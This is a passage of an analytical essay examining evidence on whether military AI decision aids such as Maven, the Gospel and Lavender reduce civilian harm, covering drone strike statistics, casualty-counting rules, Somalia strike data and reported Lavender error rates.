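Larry Lewis of CNA, who later co-wrote the study of AI and civilian harm with Ilachinski, compared drone strikes with strikes by crewed aircraft for a Pentagon office that studies the lessons of past operations. Ackerman reports that Lewis used classified military records of air strikes in Afghanistan, and of the civilians harmed in them, for the year starting in mid-2010. According to the unclassified summary, drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause civilian casualties per engagement.

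Lewis explained to Gregory that an engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that harms civilians. Drone engagements were ten times as likely as those by crewed aircraft to become incidents, but the average incident harmed about the same number of people for both types of aircraft. Lewis added that drones had not necessarily caused more casualties in total, because the two types of aircraft had carried out very different numbers of engagements. Ackerman's article opens with a different claim, that drones caused ten times more civilian casualties.

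Drones released 5.4% of the weapons that US aircraft used in Afghanistan in 2011, according to Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures reproduced by the blog Viable Opposition (2013). If drones also accounted for about 5% of engagements, and each drone engagement was ten times as likely to harm civilians as one by a crewed aircraft, drones would have caused roughly a third of the incidents that harmed civilians and crewed aircraft the other two-thirds.

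Very little else is public. In an article for the military journal *Prism*, quoted in emptywheel's *Researcher Exposes Government, Military Lies About Civilian Drone Deaths in Afghanistan*, Lewis and Sarah Holewinski of the Center for Civilians in Conflict wrote that drone operations were "statistically more likely" to cause civilian casualties. The article did not include the tenfold figure. Lewis told Ackerman he could not give the numbers behind that figure because they were classified.

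Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how precise the ratio is. Suppose 5 of 100 drone engagements harmed civilians, against 10 of 2,000 by crewed aircraft. The ratio would be ten, but with so few incidents the data would be compatible with anything from about three to about 30. With hundreds of incidents, the range would be narrow. Outsiders also cannot check which aircraft Lewis included, how he treated repeated attacks on one target, or whether he compared similar missions. Sarah Knuckey, then advising a UN inquiry into drones, asked the government to release the data with any necessary redactions.

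Unequal recording could explain part of the gap. Drones often stay to film the aftermath, so the military may learn of more of the harm they do. But this could produce a tenfold difference by itself only if harm from drones were recorded ten times as often, for example 50% of the time against 5%. That seems unlikely in Afghanistan, where US troops could visit many of the sites. The finding is also more credible because Lewis had carried out six earlier studies for the military, and a result that contradicted the president did not help his clients.

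### Training, timing and missions

Holewinski attributed the difference to training. Fighter pilots had received clear directives on protecting civilians and had practised following them, and she told Ackerman that the rate of civilian casualties from their strikes had fallen as a result. Drone crews had less of this training because commanders wanted more drone flights and crews could not fly while they were in a classroom. Lewis and Vavrichek also point to the tactics drone crews used and the division of work among people in different places. They think training and better procedures could have fixed the main causes, so they do not regard the higher risk as inherent in drones.

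The timing probably favoured the jets. Commanders in Afghanistan had been revising their guidance on air strikes for years, and Lewis and Vavrichek report that the version issued in mid-2010, as the study period began, markedly reduced civilian casualties. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) notes that drone strikes were increasing dramatically in the same period. Lewis may have compared an experienced force that had just improved with one that was growing too quickly to train properly. If so, the comparison would be fair for that year but would not reliably show what either force could do.

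The missions also differed. A reader's comment on Duck of Minerva suggested that jets might mostly have helped troops who were already fighting, while drones carried out "signature strikes", which target people for their behaviour without knowing who they are. This could have skewed the result either way. Crews have little time to check for civilians when troops need help, which should have made the jets look worse. But civilians may have fled the firefight before the jets arrived, and signature strikes depend on the kind of judgement that went wrong in Uruzgan, both of which would make the drones look worse. If the military published a breakdown by mission, it would settle the matter.

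Uruzgan also shows a weakness in sorting strikes by the aircraft that fired. A drone crew made the crucial mistake, but helicopters fired, so such a comparison would count the deaths under crewed aircraft. Gregory argues that drones often guide strikes by other aircraft and that it is a mistake to study only the strikes they carry out themselves. The same problem applies to AI decision aids because they don't fire weapons.

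### Comparisons from public records

Lewis and Vavrichek tried a similar comparison for Yemen, using data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom that logged individual US strikes. Civilians died in 19 of 69 confirmed drone strikes (27.5%) and in 8 of 107 other operations (7.5%). They call the result tentative, partly because the "other" group includes an unknown number of unconfirmed drone strikes. Journalists also investigate a strike more closely when civilians have died, so they are more likely to identify the aircraft. Drone strikes that killed civilians would therefore be confirmed as drone strikes more often than those that didn't, which alone would raise the drone group's rate.

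The table may also misclassify a major incident, which killed 44 civilians in 2009. The table must count it as a drone strike, because it lists only 28 civilian deaths from all other operations. But Amnesty International identified the weapon in the deadliest US attack in Yemen that year, at al-Majalah, as a cruise missile. If the incident were moved to the other group, drone strikes would still be about three times as likely to harm civilians, but the comparison of deaths per incident would reverse. The average would fall from 6.5 to 4.4 for drones and rise from 3.5 to 8 for other operations.

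In *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, Zenko and Wolf estimated that a drone strike outside a declared war zone was about 30 times as likely to kill a civilian as an air strike by a crewed aircraft. Their data on the two kinds of strike came from different organisations with different methods. Zenko later repeated the comparison using only US government figures in *U.S. Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, Versus Drone Strikes*. The government had acknowledged 119 civilian deaths in 12,354 air strikes in Iraq and Syria and about 90 in 473 strikes elsewhere, or roughly 20 times as many deaths per strike outside Iraq and Syria.

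Although Zenko used official data on both sides of the comparison, the main problem is that he was comparing two different wars. In Iraq and Syria, the United States was bombing an army, along with its vehicles and oil supplies, and one "strike" there destroyed 283 oil trucks. In Pakistan and Yemen, it was targeting individuals, often in their homes or cars. The figures are good evidence that strikes on individuals were dangerous to civilians, but they cannot show that a jet attacking the same house would have harmed fewer of them.

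Supporters of drones also had problems with their comparisons. Opinio Juris' *Do drones cause fewer civilian casualties than traditional combat?* (2013) used the Bureau's data to argue that only 4 (1.3%) of at least 308 people killed by drones in Pakistan between January 2012 and July 2013 were civilians. The Bureau's lower estimates for the whole campaign since 2004 were 411 civilians among 2,548 dead, or 16%. Both figures cover only drone strikes, so neither compares drones with crewed aircraft.

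By the Bureau's count, the share of US strikes in Pakistan that killed civilians fell from 64% before 2008 to 34% in 2008 and 2009, and to about 13% from 2010 to 2013. Drones carried out all of these strikes, so the type of aircraft cannot explain the fall. Better intelligence, different targets or stricter rules might. In 2013 Obama announced that the US would strike outside war zones only with "near certainty" that no civilian would be hurt. Lewis and Vavrichek found no civilian deaths in Pakistan after that, but in Yemen the share of operations that killed civilians was twice as high in early 2014 as in 2012. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of the policy's effect in Pakistan, notes that scholars have used the same tracking data to support opposite claims.

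### Who counts as a civilian

In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said of the strikes over most of the previous year that "there hasn't been a single collateral death". The Bureau replied in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, that it had credible evidence that about ten strikes had killed at least 45 civilians. According to the legal charity Reprieve, leaked documents later showed that the CIA had recorded at least one civilian casualty in April 2011, two months before Brennan spoke.

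In May 2012, The New York Times offered a possible explanation for the low official number. It reported that the government counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death. Under that rule, a strike that killed five unidentified men would add nothing to the civilian count unless someone came forward with evidence about them, and the United States had few people in those places to receive it. An official could then report no civilian deaths in good faith, even though the figure mostly reflected a lack of information about the dead.

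In 2016 the government denied using this rule. ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, states that men of military age may be non-combatants and that the government does not count all of those near a target as combatants. It adds that its civilian figures include people for whom there was too little evidence of combatant status. This contradicts the rule as The New York Times described it, but it doesn't establish what analysts were doing in 2011, and ODNI acknowledges that the review process had changed over time. ODNI also didn't release any case files that would show how much evidence was needed to classify someone as a combatant.

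International law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Lewis consulted the International Committee of the Red Cross, which confirmed that this presumption also applies when a force counts the dead. New America, a Washington think tank that tracked the strikes through press reports, instead put people of unknown status in a separate category. For Pakistan from 2004 to 2013, it listed at least 258 civilians and 198 unknowns. Lewis and Vavrichek counted the unknowns as civilians, which raised the civilian toll to 456 and the share of strikes that killed civilians from 9% to 20%. The Bureau, which had no unknown category, also arrived at 20%, so much of the apparent disagreement between the two trackers came from how they classified people of unknown status.

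The default for counting unknowns can change the direction of a trend. In July 2012, CNN used New America's data to report that the civilian death rate in Pakistan was at or close to zero. Lewis and Vavrichek found that the rate was higher than in either of the two previous years when the unknowns were included.

It can also determine which of two forces looks more careful. Suppose each kills 100 people, 25 of them civilians, but the second identifies more of the people it killed. For both forces, half of the unidentified dead are civilians.

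| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as civilians | 10 | 20 |
| Identified as fighters | 60 | 70 |
| Unidentified | 30 | 10 |
| Civilian share if the unidentified count as fighters | 10% | 20% |
| Civilian share if they are left out | 14% | 22% |
| Civilian share if they count as civilians | 40% | 30% |
| True civilian share | 25% | 25% |

B looks twice as bad as A if unidentified people are counted as fighters, but better than A if they are counted as civilians. The comparison is unfair even when the same rule is applied to both forces, because the rule affects more people in A's records than in B's. An AI system that assigned a status to everyone it detected would also shrink the unidentified group, whether or not its labels were right.

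### The 2016 figures

ODNI's summary was the first official total for strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. ODNI reported that 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. New America's yearly counts for the same years, listed in Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016), add up to 216 to 254 civilians killed in 486 strikes. The Bureau's range was 380 to 801 civilians, according to its own report, preserved by Airwars as *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016).

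The Bureau remarked that the two sides nearly agreed on how many people had died in all, with at least 2,753 by its count and 2,436 by the government's. These totals don't show whether the government relabelled civilian deaths or never recorded them. The two sides may have counted the same deaths and disagreed only about who the people were, but the numbers fit just as well if the government got the fighters right and missed about 300 civilians altogether. In that case, the two counts should match once the civilians are subtracted, and they nearly do, with 2,373 others in the Bureau's count and 2,372 in the government's. This doesn't prove that the government missed those civilians, because minimum figures from different ranges don't subtract exactly.

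A list of strikes could let outsiders check ODNI's figures, but ODNI gave no dates or locations, as the American Society of International Law noted, and no accounts of individual cases, according to The Intercept's *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll* (2016). The Bureau had published its cases one by one, so only the government could check the other's work.

ODNI said in its defence that it knew more, from intercepted communications, informants and video from before and after each strike. It might know, for example, that a man whose neighbours called him a farmer was giving orders to fighters. It also warned that terrorist groups planted false reports in the local press. Both points are reasonable, and nobody can refute them with counts taken from newspapers. Yet US forces had been confident and wrong before. After an air strike in the Afghan district of Deh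 Bala in July 2008, a military spokesman said it had hit only militants. Local people found and identified the bodies of a wedding party, and a US inquiry confirmed dozens of civilian casualties. In Pakistan and Yemen the military could seldom send anyone to inspect the site. Holewinski told Ackerman that in such places "the only information you're really getting is from the drone".

With the 2016 summary, Obama ordered the government to publish such figures every year. Common Dreams (2016) pointed out that the next president could rescind the order. The first annual release, in January 2017, listed 53 strikes and one non-combatant death for 2016. The Bureau had recorded 49 strikes and four to six civilian deaths. In March 2019 President Donald Trump revoked the reporting requirement. The Department of War still reports to Congress on civilian casualties from military operations, but its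 reports do not cover CIA strikes.

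## Somalia before and after the Maven targeting system

In December 2017 the US military brought Maven to Baledogle, a Somali airbase that its special forces used. The United States had already been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group allied with al-Qaeda, for more than a decade. Airwars has records of alleged American strikes in Somalia going back to 2007, so outsiders can compare civilian harm before and after the AI system arrived, as Shabibi did for Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026.

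In 2017, Maven did much less than the system CSIS describes. It mainly used image-recognition models to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google was the main technology partner until it withdrew in 2018 and Palantir took over. Developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. Manson adds in her book on Maven that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there. Those conditions favor testing new software in a place like Somalia, but they also give reason to expect poor records of what it did.

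### Splitting the threefold rise

Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a news summary of the analysis, gives the main figures. The death counts are minimums, like the lower end of Airwars' range for Iraq and Syria.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
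| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum count) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. The claim that AI makes each decision safer is about deaths per strike, which rose by about a third.

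The published shares correspond to about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153, or 14% and 20%. Chance alone could explain that gap, since a difference at least this large would appear about three times in ten if the true share were the same in both periods. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share runs from a fall of about a quarter to almost a tripling. This range is too narrow because it treats every strike as independent, and strikes often came in clusters. In December 2018, for example, US forces carried out six strikes around the village of Gandarshe in two days.

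The numbers are also so small that the data could easily have missed a large improvement. If Maven had halved the share of harmful strikes, to about 11 of the 153, a gap that size would still arise by chance roughly one time in nine. The lack of evidence for an improvement is therefore only weak evidence against one.

Deaths per strike are even less certain, because one strike can kill several people. On 6 December 2017 a drone strike in the village of Illimey killed five alleged civilians, according to Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019). The United States maintains that they belonged to al-Shabaab. Maven arrived the same month, so the strike could be counted in either period. If the five are among Airwars' 79 deaths in the later period, moving the strike to the earlier one would cut the rise in deaths per strike from 32% to 5%. If they are among the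 25 deaths in the earlier period, moving it to the later one would raise the increase to 72%.

### Changes in what Airwars could record

The comparison also assumes that Airwars recorded the same share of deaths in both periods. If it had recorded 50% of them before Maven and 66% after, the true number of deaths per strike would not have changed. With recording rates of 50% and 75%, the true figures would be 50 deaths in 64 strikes before Maven and 105 in 153 after, so deaths per strike would have fallen by 12% even though recorded deaths per strike rose by 32%.

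An improvement of that size is plausible. In March 2019, Amnesty International reported that five strikes in Somalia in 2017 and 2018 had killed 14 civilians. By July 2020 it had documented 21 deaths in nine strikes, all since 2017, according to Common Dreams (2020). Its investigations could therefore raise the death count for the later period but not for 2016.

The effect shows in the yearly timelines of strikes published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose records Airwars later took over. When a strike destroyed a vehicle near the village of Gobanle in August 2018, the US military announced it had killed four terrorists. Amnesty named three of the dead as civilians, one of them an employee of a telecoms company, and some witnesses said the fourth man may have been an al-Shabaab member. Amnesty also reported that a strike near Basra in December 2018 killed a farmer who had been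 watering his fields through the night. The Bureau's *Somalia* timeline for 2018 cites Amnesty for the civilian deaths in both strikes.

Airwars' totals have changed as well. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that, as of February 2020, Airwars had counted at least 71 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007, in 31 events that either the military had confirmed or at least two credible sources supported. The 2026 analysis gives a minimum of 104 deaths in just four of those years. Either Airwars has since found many more deaths, which would mean the recording rate was still changing years after the strikes, or the newer analysis includes events with weaker evidence, which would leave more room for false claims by al-Shabaab. The group benefits when people believe that American bombs have killed civilians.

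Missing strikes could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A strike that harms no civilians may go unrecorded unless the military announces it. In November 2017 the US military sent the Bureau a list of previously unreported strikes, according to Airwars, and it supplied details of others the following April. If the military disclosed fewer strikes in 2016, the earlier period would be missing strikes that harmed no civilians. Its rate of harm would then be too high, and the true rise would be larger than the one in the table.

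Some of the strikes may not have been American. *Appendix A* (2023), a table that accompanies a law article and draws on Airwars' records, lists 329 likely US air strikes on al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda in Somalia. The US military had claimed 245 of them. The other 84 could be undeclared US military strikes, CIA strikes or strikes by another country, since Kenya and Ethiopia also bomb Somalia. In September 2018 a strike hit a training school and a nearby hospital in Sakow, and al-Shabaab said that three children had died. The US military denied carrying it out, and a local news site attributed it to Kenya.

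### The same comparison with official figures

U.S. Africa Command (AFRICOM), the headquarters for American forces in Africa, recorded 14 strikes in Somalia in 2016, 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. These calendar years differ from Shabibi's periods by only a few weeks. According to The Defense Post, by April 2020 AFRICOM had acknowledged four civilian deaths in its history, two from a strike in April 2018 and two from another in February 2019.

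| | 2016–2017 | 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes counted by AFRICOM | 49 | 110 |
| Strikes with acknowledged civilian deaths | 0 | 2 |
| Acknowledged civilian deaths | 0 | 4 |

AFRICOM's figures also show more strikes and more deaths per strike after Maven arrived. Strikes increased by a factor of 2.2, which is close to the increase Airwars found. We can learn almost nothing from the increase in deaths per strike, because if two harmful strikes were placed at random among the 159, both would fall in the later period nearly half the time.

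The official count of deaths is also too incomplete to serve as a baseline. On 1 April 2018 a strike near the town of El Buur killed a woman and a child, and AFRICOM announced that it had killed five terrorists. An internal assessment that month found credible evidence of two civilian deaths, but nobody reported it properly to headquarters. Senior leaders kept telling Congress and the press that US forces had killed no civilians in Africa. In March 2019, on the day Amnesty published its report, AFRICOM repeated the claim for more than 100 strikes in Somalia, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. Under pressure from Amnesty and Congress, AFRICOM's commander then ordered a review, and the command admitted the two deaths that April (U.S. Africa Command, 2019).

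The Intercept (2023) found that the strike team had mistaken the woman and child for a man and never knew how many people it had killed. Better image recognition might prevent such a mistake. The strike happened about four months after Maven reached Somalia, but AFRICOM did not say in its announcement whether the team used the software.

AFRICOM acknowledged the other two deaths a year later. U.S. Africa Command's *Initial AFRICOM Civilian Casualty Assessment Quarterly Report* covers 27 alleged incidents in Somalia and Libya between February 2019 and March 2020. AFRICOM had closed 20 of these and accepted one. It rejected 11 because it found no US military strike at the alleged time or place, and eight because it had intelligence identifying the people it targeted as militants or showing that nobody else was hit. It classed all 19 as "unsubstantiated", a category that includes cases with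 too little information to decide. The report defines a strike as one under AFRICOM's authority, so AFRICOM could correctly reject an allegation about a CIA strike even if nobody had established whether civilians died.

The Intercept's 2020 article reports that AFRICOM assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties from 2016 to 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. A spokesman said one reason was lack of access to al-Shabaab strongholds. AFRICOM also judged one report of civilian deaths credible but did not publicly acknowledge the deaths. In January 2018, American-backed local forces attacked an Islamic school, and a Somali news site said that five children and a teacher had died. In its files, AFRICOM blames al-Shabaab for using human shields.

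### What else changed in 2017

Shabibi's comparison would have a problem even with perfect records, because the United States changed its rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before it introduced the software. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". This lifted Obama's requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. The Intercept (2019) reports that AFRICOM could also strike with less vetting by other government agencies.

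Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". AFRICOM then carried out strikes it would not have carried out before. He also said that men of military age counted as legitimate targets if observers saw them with suspected al-Shabaab members in places the US considered supportive of the group. Such a rule can increase civilian deaths and, like the counting rule The New York Times reported in 2012, keep those deaths out of official records.

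Shabibi also reports that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and that the military relied more on private contractors. Either change could have made strikes more frequent or less careful.

The timing fits the change of rules better than the arrival of Maven. PRI (2019) reported that AFRICOM had carried out 110 air strikes since June 2017. AFRICOM's totals for 2017, 2018 and early 2019 were 35, 47 and 28, which also add up to 110, so all its 2017 strikes must have come in June or later. That is about five a month, compared with little more than one a month in 2016. The pace fell to about four a month in 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia, and returned to about five in 2019. Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in Somalia* (2017) had already reported the increase in November 2017, before the software arrived, when the Bureau had tracked nearly 30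 strikes that year.

Shabibi's earlier period therefore combines about a year and a half of infrequent strikes with six months of frequent ones under looser rules. Comparing 2017 with 2018 mostly avoids this mix, because almost all the strikes in both years came after the rules were loosened. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded 35 air strikes in 2017 that killed between 0 and 15 civilians, and 45 in 2018 that killed between 2 and 11. Civilian deaths per strike fell from 0.43 to 0.24 using the higher figures, but rose from zero to 0.04 using the lower ones. The Bureau's records therefore do not show whether strikes became safer or more dangerous while the rules stayed roughly constant.

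Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence of a reduction in harm is sound. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, gets the order of events right, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise, which the analysis does not establish. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The article also says that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Maven may have helped to sustain the higher pace of strikes, since software that spots more vehicles and people would be expected to produce more of them, but it cannot explain the initial rise, which came six months before it arrived.

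A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence, avoiding wars and protecting civilians during them, and that it prepares the US military to win wars in a "responsible, precise" way. The spokesperson gave no figures on Somalia, where Palantir became involved only partway through the later period. The spokesperson also shifted the argument from harm caused by individual strikes to wars that deterrence might prevent.

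The results from Somalia are also a poor guide to Maven today because its software has changed since the early models, which often missed objects in unfamiliar terrain. Newer data may be no easier to use. Hudson reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Even if the Pentagon disclosed which of those strikes used AI, there would be very few strikes without it to compare them with.

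### Barisha: one strike with two outcomes

Maven's role in one strike in Syria is public. On an October night in 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old labourer, home from a day's work at an olive press. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

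Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three of them had bought coffee on the road and were having fun. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

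Maven's detection was correct by the usual measure of computer vision, because the vehicle it identified was there. Whether the detection led to a harmful error depends on who was inside and what the commander had reason to believe about them. If the men were fighters coming to defend al-Baghdadi, Maven may have saved American lives. If Barakat's account is true, the detection led to a lethal attack on three civilians whom the human observers had not noticed and who might otherwise have driven home.

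A study that relied on the military's finding would count Barisha as a strike with no civilian harm, while one that accepted Barakat's account would count two civilians killed and one wounded. Knowing that the strike used AI does not help determine which account is correct. The unreleased review might help, particularly if it included the video and a record of what the commander knew before the attack. The public did not learn of Maven's part in the strike until 2026, so for about seven years any outside comparison would also have wrongly grouped it with strikes made without AI.

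### More targets without more errors

Total harm can also rise when an AI decision aid makes no mistakes. The law professors Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that the laws of war permit attacks on military targets but never require them. Armed forces often leave lawful targets alone because they have moral objections, expect little benefit from an attack, or lack the staff to find and examine every target. Software can remove the staffing limit, and the number of strikes may then rise towards the most that the law allows.

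*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a human team that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If a force attacked them all, civilian deaths per strike would have to fall by more than 99% to keep the total from rising. The law would not prevent such an increase, because it bans excessive civilian harm in each attack but does not limit the total across attacks.

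However, a force also needs aircraft, munitions and crews to strike the targets it finds, and any of these may run out before the list of targets does. The argument is strongest for a force with plenty of weapons whose main shortage is intelligence staff. It is also strongest where hostility between the two sides has already weakened moral and practical reasons for restraint. Shereshevsky presents it as a theoretical argument, without data showing that AI has had this effect.

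He and Shany consider several legal remedies. One would presume an AI-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, and another would allow strikes that harm civilians only against high-value targets. Such rules would limit harm from correct identifications as well as from errors. They could also encourage a defending force to place more fighters and equipment among civilians, where the attacker would have less freedom to strike.

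Shereshevsky leaves open whether states would cause much less destruction without these systems. In a bitter urban war, a government might order its existing staff to find as many targets as they could and bomb widely anyway. AI would then account only for the strikes beyond what that staff could have prepared without it, which may be far fewer than the total number of AI-assisted strikes. In Somalia, US strikes rose from 14 in all of 2016 to about five a month in the second half of 2017, though Maven arrived only in December 2017.

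## Gaza: AI-generated targets and disputed death records

Israel went to war in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Outsiders have tens of thousands of recorded deaths to study there, most with a name, an age and an identity number, compared with only a few dozen deaths in Somalia. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that far more data on deaths exist for this war than for other conflicts. Israel has also reportedly used AI decision aids there on a large scale. If casualty records alone could show whether such tools reduce harm, the records from Gaza would be the most likely to do so.

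### What the Gospel and Lavender reportedly do

English-language reports call Habsora the Gospel. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), the structures it picks out from surveillance data reportedly include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", meaning civilian buildings that the army hits to shock people into pressuring Hamas.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers had given it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it looked for people who resembled them. A book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit,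 describes a similar "target machine". It suggests someone's score might rise if they share a WhatsApp group with a known militant, change phones every few months or move house often. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target, and at its peak the list held about 37,000 names.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right in 90% of cases. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. An officer identified as B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that it belonged to a man. The army believed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

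The Israeli military rejects this account. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces a statement in which the military calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army may attack. The military also says that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It says that analysts examine every target, as it does in the statement on its website.

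In February 2023, the head of data science at Unit 8200 gave a lecture that is hard to reconcile with the claim that no such system exists. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021, and said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, but that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. The lecture cannot show how carefully officers checked names in October 2023, and the only evidence on that is the conflicting accounts of the officers and the army.

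Outside experts have been cautious. Before the Lavender report appeared, Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, doubted that any army would let software produce finished targets. He thought it more likely that the Gospel found patterns in the data and people created the targets. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written nearly nine months into the war, he still called the facts contentious, but thought the number of targets made it less likely that people had analysed each one thoroughly. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses the reported system only as an illustration, because the facts about it are disputed.

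### What the 10% measures

If Lavender was right about 90% of the 37,000 people on its list, it was wrong about roughly 3,700. That 10% error rate is a share of the people it flagged. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 is only about one in 600 of its civilians, and the army could have used the same result to say that Lavender was right about 99.8% of civilians. The 10% is also uncertain because it comes from a sample. If staff checked 300 names, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%.

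The error rate also depends on the threshold, so a sample drawn at one threshold cannot establish the rate at another. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold when they ran short of targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. If people with lower scores are less likely to be militants, lowering the threshold adds names with a higher error rate than those already on the list. For example, if 10% of all 37,000 names were wrong but only 5% of the first 20,000 were, about 16% of the other 17,000 would be wrong.

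Intelligence staff also judged Lavender against labels they had set themselves. They could seldom be certain who belonged to Hamas, so their check measured how often the program's labels matched theirs. If they relied on the same phone records and intercepted messages as the program, both could have mislabeled the same man, and the check would have counted the error as a success. Human Rights Watch thinks the developers used "positive unlabeled learning", in which they mark some people as known members and leave everyone else unmarked. If so, the training data include no confirmed civilians, so they cannot directly show how often the program mislabels a civilian as a militant.

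It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer. +972 Magazine describes the 90% both as accuracy in identifying people affiliated with Hamas and as accuracy in identifying members of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed many people who did not fight. Government employees are generally not lawful targets, unlike members of an armed group. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If staff accepted any link to Hamas as correct, more than 10% of the people on the list were civilians.

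Wolf distinguishes between classifying someone as a target and later identifying and locating that person for an attack. Even when Lavender had classified a man correctly, the army still had to find him, often through his phone. B. said most mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army then bombed that person at home with his family. Other officers said the target was sometimes not in the house. Checking whether the named man belonged to Hamas could miss both kinds of error.

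Testing the comparative claim also requires the error rate of people doing the same work without Lavender. No such rate exists for naming tens of thousands of junior members, because officers in earlier wars had not routinely tracked them. They had built cases by hand against a few dozen senior commanders. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief may well have impaired analysts' judgement, but that does not establish how often they would have erred.

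Even if Lavender had identified every man correctly, many civilians would still have died, because the army attacked these men in their homes. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, close to the figures from Breaking the Silence and The New York Times. Suppose the army strikes 100 homes, each strike kills the named man and five civilians, and ten of the named men are not militants. The strikes kill 510 civilians: 500 bystanders and the ten misidentified men. A perfect classifier would have prevented 60 of these deaths, or 12%, those of the ten men and the 50 bystanders killed with them. The other 450 civilians died in strikes on correctly identified militants, and the army had accepted their deaths in advance if it knew they were there.

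The army may not have known how many people were in a building it bombed. It tracked more than a million phones across 620 sections of Gaza to estimate how many people had left the north. Human Rights Watch warns that locating phones by cell tower is imprecise, and that many people could not charge their phones after Israel cut the power lines. A full building could therefore have looked empty. Three officers also said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save more expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs often destroyed the whole house. The military says that most of the munitions it uses are precision-guided, which could be true even if it used unguided ones on these targets.

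Sylvia also cites +972 Magazine's report that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. If the report is correct, Israel may have no outcome data on the strikes that relied most heavily on Lavender, and the 10% error rate would describe a list that nobody compared with the people killed.

### How a death enters the records

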